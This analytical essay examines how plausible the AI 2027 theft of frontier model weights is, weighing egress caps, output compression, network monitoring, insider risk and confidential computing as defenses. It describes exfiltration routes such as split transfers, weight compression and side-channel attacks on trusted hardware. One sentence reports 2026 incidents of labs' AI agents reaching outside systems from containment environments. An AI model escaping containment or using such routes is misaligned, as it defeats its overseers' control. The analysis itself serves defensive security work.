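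The assumption looks weaker in 2026 for models that serve the public. Frontier models whose sizes are public or credibly reported take up a few terabytes. The same books would be more than three times as large as a 3 TB model, even with compression that nobody has yet shown to be practical. Without compression, a datacenter that sends 1 to 10 TB of text a day would send 3 TB in seven hours to three days. A public service therefore can't keep its total output below the size of its model for long.

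A looser cap can still prevent a two-hour theft. If a company allowed only as much outgoing data as its customers need, a thief who used the whole allowance would need at least seven hours to take 3 TB. Greenblatt doubts that a thief could use most of that allowance. Fake customer traffic on that scale would be hard to keep up, and hiding data in real answers tends to make them noticeably worse. A thief limited to a tenth of the allowance would need at least 70 hours.

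Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force attackers to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that they would be a useful defense even without such a guarantee. He is not a security expert, and none had reviewed the proposal. He suggested cables that physically cannot carry more than a set rate, and several independent meters built from different hardware. A thief could still smuggle out a storage device, but Greenblatt would count it as a big win if attackers had to resort to physical methods. A thief could also run the model on the hacked servers, which Greenblatt considers harmful but probably much less bad than losing the weights.

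### Caps in use and in standards

At least one frontier developer, Anthropic, has adopted such limits. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the environments that hold its model weights. Its security systems can also block unusual outgoing traffic. Anthropic hoped to lower the limits until even an attacker who had largely compromised its other systems would find it very difficult to take the weights out before being detected, but it had not yet done so at the time.

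Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the fuller account of these measures, describes the limits on outgoing traffic as experimental, whereas many of the company's other controls follow established practice. To set up the limits, Anthropic had to find out where its data were going, which also helped it detect attacks. It added that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. The protections as a whole were not designed to stop state attackers or insiders working for a state, the two threats that AI 2027 combines.

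Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 still lists limits on outgoing traffic among its controls. The 2025 documents give no rate, so outsiders can't work out whether a theft under these limits would take hours or months.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much stricter version. This preliminary draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security staff from frontier laboratories and aims to make RAND's highest security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. The draft places the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated zones within a network that has no outside connections. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps outgoing data at a fixed rate, so that the cap still holds if the other defenses fail or nobody notices the attack.

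The draft lets each organization set the rate based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Like Greenblatt's proposal, it assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary, and it requires other controls where this isn't true. The assumption is more reasonable here than for a public service, because the draft is mainly meant for a laboratory close to automating its AI research, where a model's most valuable work is internal.

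A laboratory can also reduce how much data has to leave an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its answers, or placing systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave. They also describe a setup in which the protected model sends out only a general plan for an experiment, and less capable models outside carry it out.

These caps require each enclave to fit in one facility and anything too large for the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the caps might make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. One speculative alternative is to carry the training updates between sites once a day.

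### Shrinking the legitimate traffic

A company can set a lower cap if customers need less data, so Redwood Research's proposal includes a way to compress the model's answers. Copies of a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, run both inside and outside the protected zone. The strong model writes the answer inside, and the weak model estimates how likely each token was. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, then uses very few bits for likely tokens and more for surprising ones. The copy outside reverses the process and recovers the exact text.

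In a small test for the proposal, the researcher Fabien Roger trained a small open model to imitate a larger one and used it to compress the larger model's output. He got below 1 bit per token, compared with about 16 bits uncompressed. Getting below 0.1 bits looked unlikely without further measures. The test made compression easier because the larger model always chose its most likely next token.

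*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) extends this with three methods. The safest one recovers the exact text. Language models can compress ordinary text to about a tenth of its size, while the common program gzip compresses it to about a third. Chatbot text can be harder to compress, but small add-ons trained on particular subjects halved its compressed size, to roughly a tenth of the original.

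Customers often need a good answer more than an exact wording. So before compressing an answer, the researchers also asked the model to restate it as briefly as possible. This reduced the text to about 3% of its original size on one mathematics and one coding benchmark.

Rinberg and colleagues' most radical method sends only ten bits. A small model outside attempts the problem, asks the strong model ten yes-or-no questions about its solution, and then revises its answer. A copy of the small model inside can work out what the questions will be, so only the ten replies need to cross the boundary. The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the small model and Claude Opus 4.5 as the strong one. Among problems that Haiku initially got wrong but the stronger models could solve, the exchange fixed 23 to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7 to 38% on harder ones.

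Much of this improvement came from the extra round of thinking rather than from Opus. When Haiku answered its own questions, it fixed 19% of these problems on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 23% when Opus answered. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Haiku did slightly better alone, at 11% versus 7%. Ten bits are too few for a service that has to answer reliably, and the researchers propose falling back on the other two methods when the exchange fails.

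The more reliable methods would still make a large difference to a cap. Their ratios appear to be relative to plain text, which takes about four bytes per token. The estimate of 1 to 10 TB a day already assumes two bytes per token, so the saving against it is only about half as large. The table shows how long a thief would need to send out 3 TB if the cap exactly matched the customers' needs and the thief used the whole allowance.

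| How the answers leave | Cap for 1 TB of text a day | Theft of 3 TB | Cap for 10 TB of text a day | Theft of 3 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed tokens | 1 TB a day | 3 days | 10 TB a day | 7 hours |
| Compressed, exact text | 200 GB a day | 15 days | 2 TB a day | 36 hours |
| Rewritten and compressed | 60 GB a day | 50 days | 600 GB a day | 5 days |

In practice, a cap would have to be set somewhat above expected traffic, which helps the thief, but the thief would find it hard to use the whole allowance. Rewriting also wouldn't suit every customer, since someone who orders a long report or a particular piece of code may not accept a shorter substitute.

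### Peaks, pictures and several sites

Demand varies over the day, so a simple speed limit has to allow for the busiest moment. Suppose a service sends 1 TB a day on average but peaks at five times that rate. A limit set at that peak would allow 5 TB a day, enough to steal 3 TB in about 14 hours. The usual solution is to also limit the total sent over a longer period. With a daily allowance of 1.2 TB, the same theft would take two and a half days, and the service could still handle short peaks.

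Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype has both kinds of alert, one at 1 MB/s and one at 2 GB in an hour. Their software took a reading only every 15 seconds, so the rate alert could miss a short burst between readings, but the hourly total would still include it. They also warn that whoever controls the servers could easily fake the readings of a software-only monitor. The SL5 draft's hardware requirement addresses that weakness, at least as long as the thief can't reach the hardware.

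Images are harder to accommodate. In the same experiment, generating one image every two seconds produced peaks of about 700 KB/s between the servers, roughly 70 times the average for text. Video needed less because each clip took so long to compute. These were small models on four chips, so the ratios may differ at a frontier company. Brown and colleagues' estimates in the previous section also depended heavily on whether a service sent images and speech. A company can avoid much of the problem by running its image and video models outside the protected zone, if it can accept a higher risk that they will be stolen.

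Legitimate copies of the weights are a more awkward exception. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that loading a model onto their servers was enough to break the 1 MB/s threshold. They suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending the weights through a trusted server that checks them first. Loading doesn't count against an egress limit at the receiving site, because the data are coming in. But the site that sends the update would need an exception to the cap, which a thief could use to get the weights out. Delivering the weights on physical drives would avoid that exception. A 3 TB checkpoint fits on a single drive, so OpenBrain could supply its three Agent-2 datacenters with three drives a day, though that would be slow and inconvenient.

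The caps at a company's different sites also add up. Ten datacenters that each allow 1 TB a day allow 10 TB in total, so a thief who controlled them all could take 3 TB in about seven hours. But the thief would have to break into each one without being caught and take pieces of the same version of the model. Someone with access to only one site would still need three days. Total outgoing traffic is harder to control when some of the servers belong to other companies. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent security. Its examples, which may not be a complete list, include audit logs and several reviewers for new code, but not egress limits.

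### The scenario's own fix

In AI 2027, American officials are satisfied by May 2027 that the weights are secure for now. According to a note to that passage, nobody steals Agent-3, the successor to Agent-2, because its file is around 10 TB at full precision and OpenBrain has closed a number of fast internet connections out of its datacenters. A theft like that of Agent-2 would now take over three months. AI 2027 predicts that closing the connections, a quick fix, would slow OpenBrain's research only slightly.

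Moving 10 TB in 90 days requires an average of 111 GB a day, or 1.3 MB/s. By the estimate above, a single server with 72 chips can generate text faster than that. The ordinary text output of a datacenter that serves the public is 9 to 90 times that rate.

The cap is generous for a model that only employees use. OpenBrain has about 3,000 people in early 2026, so 111 GB a day gives each of them 37 MB, or about 180 short books, far more than anyone could read. The AI workers need much more. In March 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at 30 times human speed, and AI 2027 puts human thinking at 10 words a second. If all the copies' thoughts were text, they would fill about 14 TB a day, about 125 times the cap. This is only a rough measure because Agent-3 doesn't think in ordinary text, but nearly all of its work would have to stay inside the datacenters. Any site that depended on the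 others for data would need drives or a protected private link.

OpenBrain keeps Agent-3 in-house, so the fix is consistent with the plot. But Agent-3-mini, the cheaper model it releases to the public in July, could hardly share the same connection. A service that sends out 1 TB of text a day would fit under the cap only with the strongest reliable compression in the table above, and one that sends out 10 TB would not fit at all.

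The cap protects much less against a thief who compresses the weights. With the 16-fold compression that Brown and colleagues claim, the theft would take less than six days instead of three months. To restore the three months, OpenBrain would have to lower the cap to about 7 GB a day. The researchers' results for the larger of their two test models suggest that such heavy compression might ruin a frontier model. But if "full precision" means 16 bits per weight, milder compression to 4 bits would cut the file to 2.5 TB and the theft to about 22 days, probably with little loss of quality.

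By Dean's definitions, the fix puts OpenBrain at WSL4, which requires it to withstand an attempt lasting up to two months. A thief who shrank the file by just over a third could get it out within that time. The cap therefore supports the rating only if the thief doesn't shrink the file that much, or if OpenBrain's other defenses are likely to catch a theft that lasts for weeks.

### The restriction OpenBrain should already have had

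Dean says the main challenge in reaching WSL3 is restricting fast internet connections out of datacenters, and he rates OpenBrain at WSL3 by December 2026. Two months later, the thieves find a datacenter with 100 GB/s of outgoing capacity and no effective cap. OpenBrain closes the connections only after the theft.

The two accounts are compatible if WSL3 allows very loose limits on outgoing traffic. WSL3 is only meant to stop criminals and industrial spies, and OpenBrain might do that by keeping them away from the weights. To keep an 8 TB model from leaving within two months by capping traffic alone, OpenBrain would have to hold the flow to about 1.5 MB/s. (Dean's table has a lower figure for that month, 2.5 TB a month, or about 1 MB/s.) The theft in the scene averages 0.42 GB/s, about 270 times the higher of these two rates. If the limits were stricter than that, the thieves must have found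 a way around them, which AI 2027 doesn't describe.

OpenBrain also had good reason to limit outgoing traffic earlier. In the scenario, the fix is quick and cheap, and Anthropic had begun to limit its own outgoing traffic in May 2025, nearly two years before the fictional theft. If the later cap of 111 GB a day had been in place in February 2027, Agent-2's 3 TB would have taken 27 days to leave.

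## Whether network monitoring would stop the transfer in time

OpenBrain has no effective cap on outgoing traffic in February 2027, so once the transfer starts, the company can stop it only by noticing the theft and cutting the connection. In the main story of AI 2027, OpenBrain notices the theft too late. A competent company might stop the transfer in time, depending on what its monitoring can detect and how quickly the company responds to an alarm.

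### What defenders see

The basic tool for network monitoring is the flow record, which shows which address sent data to which other address, when, and how many bytes, but not the content. Flow records can arrive late because equipment usually sends one when a connection closes or after a fixed interval. A common default for that interval is half an hour, though administrators can shorten it to a minute. With the default, the first record of a long connection could arrive half an hour into a two-hour theft.

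To tell whether a flow is unusual, defenders need a baseline of normal traffic from the same machines. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues builds on a US government catalog of security controls, which recommends looking for departures from the expected volume and type of traffic. This works best where traffic varies little. Brown and colleagues point out that inference servers behave predictably because they only take in users' inputs and return answers in a consistent format. Even in the slow version of the theft, each server sends about 12 times as much data as it could generate in text.

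Content inspection, which searches outgoing traffic for protected material, would fail here because the thieves send the weights encrypted. But defenders can allow out only traffic they recognize as legitimate. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends enforced formats and quotas for outgoing data, and a rule that every message leaving an inference server must match a request that came in. Under that rule, a server couldn't start sending out 100 GB on its own. Someone outside would have to request the data, which would give the defender an account to investigate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly proposes that applications reach the model only through a narrow interface, with exfiltration detection there.

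The bluntest defense is for network equipment to block every connection to an address that isn't on an approved list, so nobody has to judge whether the traffic looks suspicious. The list for Agent-2's servers could be very short, since they have no outside customers. But an approved destination may itself be insecure. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents that Unit 42, the security company's response team, investigated. In 23% of them, attackers used a third party's online software, often through a connection that the victim trusted.

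Because the thieves split the checkpoint, the flow records show at least 25 smaller transfers instead of a single 3 TB one, and each connection stands out less. But the total leaving the datacenter still rises by 3 TB, and each server still sends far more data than its work would explain, to addresses its work doesn't require it to contact. Splitting therefore helps the thieves much less against defenders who add up traffic by server and by site than against those who look at connections one at a time.

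Many organizations don't connect the evidence of an attack quickly enough. Palo Alto Networks found that the evidence was often already in the logs, but teams had to piece it together from disconnected sources during the attack. Many organizations run 50 or more security products, which makes this harder.

### From the alert to the disconnection

Monitoring stops a theft only if an alert fires, someone believes it, someone with the authority to cut the connection decides to do so, and a person or a machine cuts it before the transfer finishes.

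Suppose the alert takes 10 minutes to fire and an analyst needs 20 more to rule out a backup or a misconfigured server. Reaching an executive who is willing to take a datacenter offline takes another 20, and closing the connections takes 5. The transfer would then stop 55 minutes after it began. These times are invented, but they would be reasonably good for the early morning, when OpenBrain's alarm goes off.

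Whether that is soon enough depends on how the thieves send the file. If they spread the transfer evenly over two hours, they would have 46% of the checkpoint when the alert fired, which is not a working model. If they used one server at a time at 1 GB/s, they would have finished five minutes before the alert. If all 25 servers sent at once, the transfer would also have ended before the alert, and only an automatic block could have stopped it.

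A company that cuts the connection in time must also remove the thieves' access, or they can come back for the rest of the weights. This is why *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends an established response procedure and a way to revoke privileged users' access quickly.

In the main story of AI 2027, the first two steps succeed, but Agent-1 only alerts people, and nothing in the story gives it the power to block the traffic itself. On this reading, OpenBrain loses the weights mainly because nobody had authorized a fast response. That is believable for a company that had not prepared for such a theft, but the lack of authorization is one of the easier weaknesses to fix, unless the insider can switch the monitoring off.

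### A constant chance of detection

A simple model shows why a thief might hurry. Suppose the chance of detection is the same in every hour, and defenders catch half of all intrusions within some time h. The share of transfers of length t that escape detection is then

share that escapes = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

If a defender needs 24 hours to catch half of all intrusions, the chance of detection is about 2.8% per hour, and a two-hour transfer escapes 94% of the time. A 90-day transfer would escape a defender who needs a week to catch half of all intrusions only about once in 7,400 attempts. The slower defender does far better because the thief has to stay hidden for much longer. A cap on outgoing traffic helps the people watching the network by lengthening the transfer.

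The thief can also succeed despite being detected before the two-hour transfer ends. If the defender takes an hour to respond, an alert in the second hour comes too late, and the thief's chance of success rises from 94% to 97%. To meet Dean's 95% standard against a two-hour transfer, the defender would have to detect and stop half of all such thefts within 28 minutes.

A fast transfer is more visible than a slow one, so the chance of detection per hour isn't constant. Moving 3 TB in 90 days requires an average of about 0.4 MB/s, and moving it in two hours requires 1,080 times that rate. If the chance of detection per hour rises in proportion to the transfer rate, hurrying gains the thief nothing, because 1,080 times the risk lasts for a 1,080th of the time. For that to hold in the example above, a defender who catches half of the slow transfers within a week would have to catch half of the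 fast ones within about nine minutes. Hurrying lowers the thief's overall risk if the hourly risk rises less steeply than the transfer rate, and increases it if the hourly risk rises more steeply.

The objection seems right about the alert. A company with an alarm for unusually large flows should get an alert about the two-hour theft within minutes, and a constant 2.8% per hour would be far too pessimistic. But the later steps don't speed up in proportion. An analyst may believe a huge anomaly sooner than a small one, yet reaching an executive takes just as long. So a thief has a fairly strong reason to hurry if the company relies on people to respond, and a weak one if it blocks such traffic automatically.

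### Measured times from real intrusions

Intruders already work at about the speed that AI 2027 describes. The fastest quarter of the intrusions that Unit 42 investigated between October 2024 and September 2025 reached exfiltration in 72 minutes, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026). A year earlier, the figure was 285 minutes. *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (Sivesind, 2026) adds that some simulated attacks with AI assistance took 25 minutes.

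The 72 minutes run from first access to when data begin to leave, so they don't include the transfer. A two-hour theft would leave 48 minutes for it. Moving 3 TB in that time requires just over 1 GB/s, which is about the maximum rate for a single server in the scene.

Stealing Agent-2 would probably be harder than the thefts in Unit 42's cases in some ways and easier in others. The cases come from every major industry, and few of the victims are likely to have protected their data as heavily as OpenBrain protects Agent-2. Most of the stolen files were probably also much smaller than a checkpoint. But the thieves in AI 2027 start their two hours with an insider's credentials and years of infiltration behind them, which ordinary criminals don't have.

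Defenders are much slower. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarizes the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage it was 122 days. Containing the intrusion takes additional time. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of all cases and learned of the intrusion from someone else in the rest.

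The table shows the formula's results for these medians. Agent-2's 3 TB would have taken 27 days to transfer under the cap that OpenBrain adopts after the theft.

| Time to find half of all intrusions | 2-hour transfer escapes | 27-day transfer escapes | 90-day transfer escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 94% | Almost never | Almost never |
| 7 days | 99% | 7% | 0.01% |
| 14 days (median for all cases) | 99.6% | 26% | 1% |
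| 122 days (median for espionage) | Over 99.9% | 86% | 60% |

The last row shows that if a laboratory were as slow to find spies as Mandiant's typical espionage victim, a theft that took three months would succeed more often than not. A cap gives the laboratory more time to detect a theft, but it only helps if somebody is monitoring the network during that time.

The real odds could be better or worse. A spy who reads a few documents is harder to find than one who sends out gigabytes every day, and frontier labs presumably watch their networks more closely than the average company does. But the medians leave out intrusions that nobody has found. Some intruders also hide in routers and similar devices, which often can't run security software. Kutscher describes such malware going unnoticed for nearly 400 days, while many companies delete their logs after 90. A compromised router is a particular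 problem because defenders may depend on it for their flow records.

### Two very large thefts

Real thefts of terabytes would test monitoring more directly, but the public evidence about them is poor. Yee's CNN report, *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*, describes a seller who claimed to have taken more than 10 petabytes (10,000 TB) from the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin. The alleged hacker told the security researcher Marc Hofer that the extraction took about six months. Experts who had spoken to the hacker and seen samples believed that nobody had detected the extraction while it was happening.

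Those figures imply an average of about 0.6 GB/s, which is faster than the 0.42 GB/s needed to move Agent-2's weights in two hours. At that rate, the 3 TB of weights would take about 80 minutes to transfer. If the claim is true, the center lost more than 3,000 times as much data as Agent-2's checkpoint contains.

The claim may well be exaggerated. CNN could not verify where the data came from or how the hacker got it, and the figures for volume and duration come from people with something to sell. Several experts thought the samples looked genuine, but a few samples can't confirm a total of 10 petabytes.

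Dakota Cary of the security firm SentinelOne told CNN that the hacker had sent the data to several servers, which defenders are less likely to notice than one large flow to one place. He didn't consider the method especially sophisticated. This supports AI 2027's idea that splitting a transfer can help, at least against a weak defender. But the center serves more than 6,000 clients, many of whom probably move large research files in and out, so its normal traffic must be much harder to characterize than that of a server that only answers prompts.

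Badanjak (2022) reported in *Haker tvrdi* that a seller calling himself ChinaDan had offered what he said were 23 TB of data on a billion Chinese citizens. That would be almost eight times the size of Agent-2's checkpoint. Yee writes that the database had been openly accessible on the internet for more than a year. Nobody has published how long the copying took, so the case shows only that a collection of that size can stay exposed for a long time before its owner reacts.

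In both cases, the public learned of the theft because the seller advertised it. A state that stole model weights would keep quiet, so a laboratory couldn't count on finding out that way. The cases are also weak evidence of how often monitoring fails, since a company that stops a theft rarely has a reason to announce it.

### Watching an AI datacenter

Monitoring tools that work in an ordinary company may not work in an AI datacenter. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares common security standards with the needs of datacenters that train frontier models, and warns that established monitoring techniques may be infeasible at the throughput these sites require. The standards are mostly designed for monitoring traffic that crosses the outer boundary. But in a training cluster, the chips exchange enormous amounts of data inside that boundary,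 over networks with no points where defenders could inspect the traffic.

This is a serious problem for anyone trying to catch the thieves as they move between servers. It matters less for catching the transfer, because the weights still have to cross the outer boundary, and defenders need only the volume and destination to raise an alarm. Very fast equipment often records only a sample of the packets, the small units in which networks carry data. But 3 TB is about 2 billion packets at typical sizes, so even a sample of one in 10,000 would contain about 200,000 of them. High throughput alone should therefore not prevent defenders from detecting the transfer.

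The report also finds that the industry lacks a common vocabulary for incidents such as weight theft, and it recommends written response plans for them. Such a plan could speed up the middle two steps, because the analyst would already know whom to call.

There is little public evidence on how well laboratories monitor their own networks. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated informally that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She also said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, where a monitor at the edge of the datacenter wouldn't detect them leaving. She listed the effectiveness of containment and monitoring at SL5 as an open research problem. In several incidents in 2026, laboratories' own AI agents reached outside systems from environments meant to contain them, which suggests the laboratories had less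 control over outgoing connections than they believed.

The government catalog behind the SL5 draft calls for regular exfiltration tests, which check whether an organization's defenses would stop data from leaving. A laboratory could run such a test with a harmless 3 TB file and time all four steps of its response, from the first alert to the disconnection. The result would be better evidence about the scene in AI 2027 than any industry median, though the laboratory would have good reason not to publish it.

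### The cost of automatic blocking

A machine can complete all four steps in seconds if the company has given it permission beforehand. Anthropic's blocking of unusual outgoing traffic appears to work this way, and security companies recommend the same approach more widely. Sean Malone, head of security at BeyondTrust, told Sivesind that companies should rehearse and automate their first 30 minutes of response, including cutting off outgoing channels. Many security companies sell the tools for this and so have an interest in recommending it, but the advice makes sense if a theft could take only two hours.

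The drawback is that a false alarm then interrupts the service. Suppose a rule checks the traffic once a minute and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, or about 53 times a year. If each one took the service down for 10 minutes, customers would lose almost nine hours of service a year. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue earns about $1.1 million an hour, so the direct loss would be about $10 million.

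That is small next to the $40 billion that OpenBrain spends on computing in 2026. But the company would also lose customers who need a reliable service, and it would pay every year for protection against a theft that might never happen. If real thefts are rare, nearly every alarm will be false, and the staff will be tempted to ignore the alarms or loosen the rule. An outsider who learned what triggers the block might also set it off to disrupt the service.

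A company can avoid much of this by blocking less. It could cut off only connections to unapproved addresses, which most customers would never notice. It could also slow suspicious traffic while people investigate. An automatic limit of 1 MB/s per server would lengthen the theft from two hours to 33, enough time to reach an executive and discuss what to do.

A false alarm would do even less harm on the servers in the scene, where it would mainly delay data traveling between OpenBrain's own sites. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that lost computing time complicates decisions about containment, and a long interruption could delay research that depends on several sites. But closing a datacenter's outside connections for ten minutes doesn't stop the chips inside from working. OpenBrain could have let software block the transfer before people checked the alarm.

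## What an insider's credentials give access to

In AI 2027, the thieves start with an insider's administrator credentials for several of OpenBrain's servers. To get a usable copy of Agent-2, they need the weights to be on those servers, and they also need the keys to decrypt them and permission to send data out of the datacenter. A careless company might give one administrator all of this access, but a company can also divide it among different people and machines so that any single account gives access to very little.

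### How many people could be the insider

Dean's figure of about 1,000 employees working with the weights in late 2024 roughly fits an account from Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security. In Rodriguez and Harris's August interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), he said that hundreds of people had access even at the laboratories he thought took security most seriously. Many of them needed it because they developed the models, ran the infrastructure or studied the models' inner workings.

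Nevo considered this far too many. He doubted that any chief executive has even 50 employees whom he or she can be 98% sure wouldn't steal the weights. But suppose one did, and gave all 50 full access. If each person has a chance p of leaking the weights and n people have access, then

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With n = 50 and p = 2%, the result is 64%.

Dean also estimates how many employees are compromised, but his figures concern algorithmic secrets, not weights. He counts people as privileged if they are authorized to see more than 10% of the most useful 20 KB of secrets from the past 30 days, and as compromised if they also leak to the other side. He estimates that the compromised share of privileged employees starts at 0.5%, roughly the share of spies among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project, and peaks at 1% in 2026. With about 2,000 privileged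 employees by December 2026, that makes 20 compromised people at OpenBrain.

It doesn't follow that 20 people could steal Agent-2. Someone who passes on a few pages of notes may have no access to the weights, or may refuse to help with a theft that OpenBrain is likely to notice. A company can also restrict access to weights and to algorithmic insights separately. As RAND points out in another report, weights can sit on a few secured servers, while algorithmic insights spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

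Dean's rates are still useful for seeing how Nevo's result changes with the number of people.

| People with access | At least one compromised, at 0.5% | At 1% | At 2% | At least two compromised, at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 22% | 39% | 64% | 9% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% | 98% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The formula treats each person's risk as independent of everyone else's. Spies approach the people they think most likely to agree, and companies vet some employees more closely than others, so the percentages are only illustrative. Cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 helps, but it leaves a lot of risk if the thief needs only one person.

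### How a state finds its insider

According to Nevo, intelligence services are usually cleverer than the stranger employers tend to imagine, who offers a loyal employee millions and is refused. They may build a story around the employee's beliefs, for example by telling someone who thinks AI should be open to everyone that the weights will go to an organization that shares this goal. They may ask for harmless favors first and later use those favors as blackmail. Some states threaten relatives, and a well-resourced service can train a strong candidate and send them to apply for a job.

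Such an insider can go undetected for many years. Nevo's example is Ana Montes, an American intelligence analyst who opposed US policy in Central America and passed information to Cuba from 1985 to 2001. He adds that colleagues often suspect something, so a company that encourages them to report their suspicions is more likely to find the spy in time.

In the best-known prosecution of an AI company insider, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding copied thousands of pages about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account over roughly a year, beginning in May 2022, while he had undisclosed ties to technology companies in China. His case supports AI 2027's claim that an insider can keep taking algorithmic secrets for a long time. It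 is much weaker evidence about the theft of weights, because thousands of pages take up a tiny fraction of the 3 TB that the thieves take in the scene.

### What a second person's approval adds

Under the rules Anthropic described in May 2025, an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

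The physical key helps most when the insider is unaware of the theft. A thief who has tricked an employee into revealing a password still can't log in without the key. It does nothing against a willing insider, who can use their own key.

The second approval is meant to stop a willing or coerced insider. As the last column of the table shows, it works well if few people have access. If 50 people have access and each has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that the thieves could find two helpers is 9%, compared with 39% for one. With 1,000 people, the second approval adds almost no protection unless the company also limits who may approve requests. An honest approver might also accept a plausible reason for a thief's request. Automatic expiry limits how long a stolen permission is useful, but a few hours is long enough for the theft in AI 2027.

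A bigger problem is that this rule covers employees who ask for access to the weights. The insider in AI 2027 may never have to ask, because an administrator looks after the machines where the weights are routinely loaded. To block this route, OpenBrain would have to require a second person for administrator sessions on inference servers and for changes to the software that runs on them. Anthropic requires extra reviews for some changes to its most sensitive code and assigns particular teams to own the critical parts.

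### From the server to the outside

An administrator can usually run any program on a server. An approved-software list prevents this by blocking every program that isn't on it. Anthropic uses such lists on its own devices, mainly against less sophisticated malware. On an inference server, a list could stop thieves from running their own tool to collect the weights and split them into pieces. But if the same administrator can edit the list, it only delays the thieves briefly and perhaps produces a log entry.

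Nevo suggests limiting what people can do with the weights, even people with a good reason to use them. Most researchers would work through programs that security experts have already checked, as customers do when they send prompts to a model. Those who need to run their own code could do so on a secure server that returns only about 100 bits per second, which he considers as much as a person can take in. At that rate, copying out 3 TB would take about 7,600 years, or more than seven years with 1,000 accounts at once. For the rare project that needs more, the researcher would work in a secured room and take no data out.

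These limits make research less convenient. Some employees complained to Nevo's team about having to use only approved code. An image of a chart would also take up too many bits to send, so the server would have to send the underlying numbers and let the researcher's computer draw the chart.

The limits also don't apply to the people who maintain the underlying servers. To restrict them, a company can separate server administration from network administration, so that the person who can start a transfer can't change which outside addresses the server may contact. If each team has ten people and Dean's 1% rate applies, the chance that a given team includes a compromised person is about 10%, and the chance that both do is about 1%. A spy service that recruits deliberately would have a better chance than this, but the separation would mean it had to recruit more people, with more chances of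 being reported.

AI 2027 mentions only one insider. So either OpenBrain lets its server administrators change the network rules, or the network already allows inference servers to send large amounts of data to unknown addresses. Both would be poor practice for a company protecting its most valuable model.

### Why an administrator can't simply read the weights

Companies routinely encrypt data stored on disks and sent over networks, but a machine normally has to decrypt the data in its working memory to compute with it. Anyone who controls the operating system, or the hypervisor that runs several virtual machines on one server, can read that memory, and an administrator has this kind of control.

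Confidential computing is meant to take it away. As elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, explains, the processor sets up a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. For a model, the process works roughly like this:

1. The weights reach the server in encrypted form.
2. The chip produces an attestation, a signed statement of what hardware it is, what code it has loaded and whether the protected area is in a trustworthy state. It signs with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
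3. The laboratory checks the attestation before it lets the machine decrypt the weights.
4. The protected area decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out the answer.

RAND's conditions for SL4, the level meant to stop ordinary state operations, are stricter. The key that encrypts the weights must be created inside the protected area and stay there. The area may run only signed code that experts have audited, and that code must be unable to output the weights, the key or any intermediate results. The hardware must also resist physical attacks, which RAND thought GPUs did not yet do in 2024.

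Under these conditions, an administrator can shut down the server or delete the virtual machine but can't read the weights inside it, so the scene needs a side channel.

Attestation shows that approved code is running on genuine hardware, but not that the code is safe. Someone at the company has to write and sign that code, and Nevo lists the people who set up the system among the threats that confidential computing doesn't address. An insider who could get a harmful version approved wouldn't need a side channel. That person would be much more useful to Chinese intelligence than a server administrator, so the rule requiring several reviewers for each change matters at least as much as the encryption.

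### Side channels and published attacks

A side-channel attack uses the physical effects of a computation to uncover secret information. Nevo gives the example of RSA, a common encryption method that consists mostly of multiplying and squaring numbers. The two operations use different amounts of electricity, so someone who measures the power over time can work out the secret key within minutes. The thieves in AI 2027 may not need special equipment, because software on the same machine can sometimes detect the processor's physical effects.

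Nvidia's H100, the first GPU with confidential computing, had some weaknesses of this sort. According to elsiejang1, the timing of its memory transfers could leak information, and some control data remained unencrypted. The chip also protected its memory in use with access rules instead of encryption. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, added encryption for traffic between GPUs working together on a large model.

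Academic researchers broke several forms of confidential computing in 2025 and early 2026, mostly on the ordinary processors (CPUs) that work alongside AI chips. Two of the attacks required physical access. Battering RAM, by a team led from KU Leuven in Belgium, used a device costing about $50 to get around memory protection on Intel and AMD servers. TEE.fail, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix, used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract the keys that sign attestations on newer servers. Someone with those keys can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The researchers showed that this also undermined Nvidia's protection for AI chips, because that protection relies partly on the CPU.

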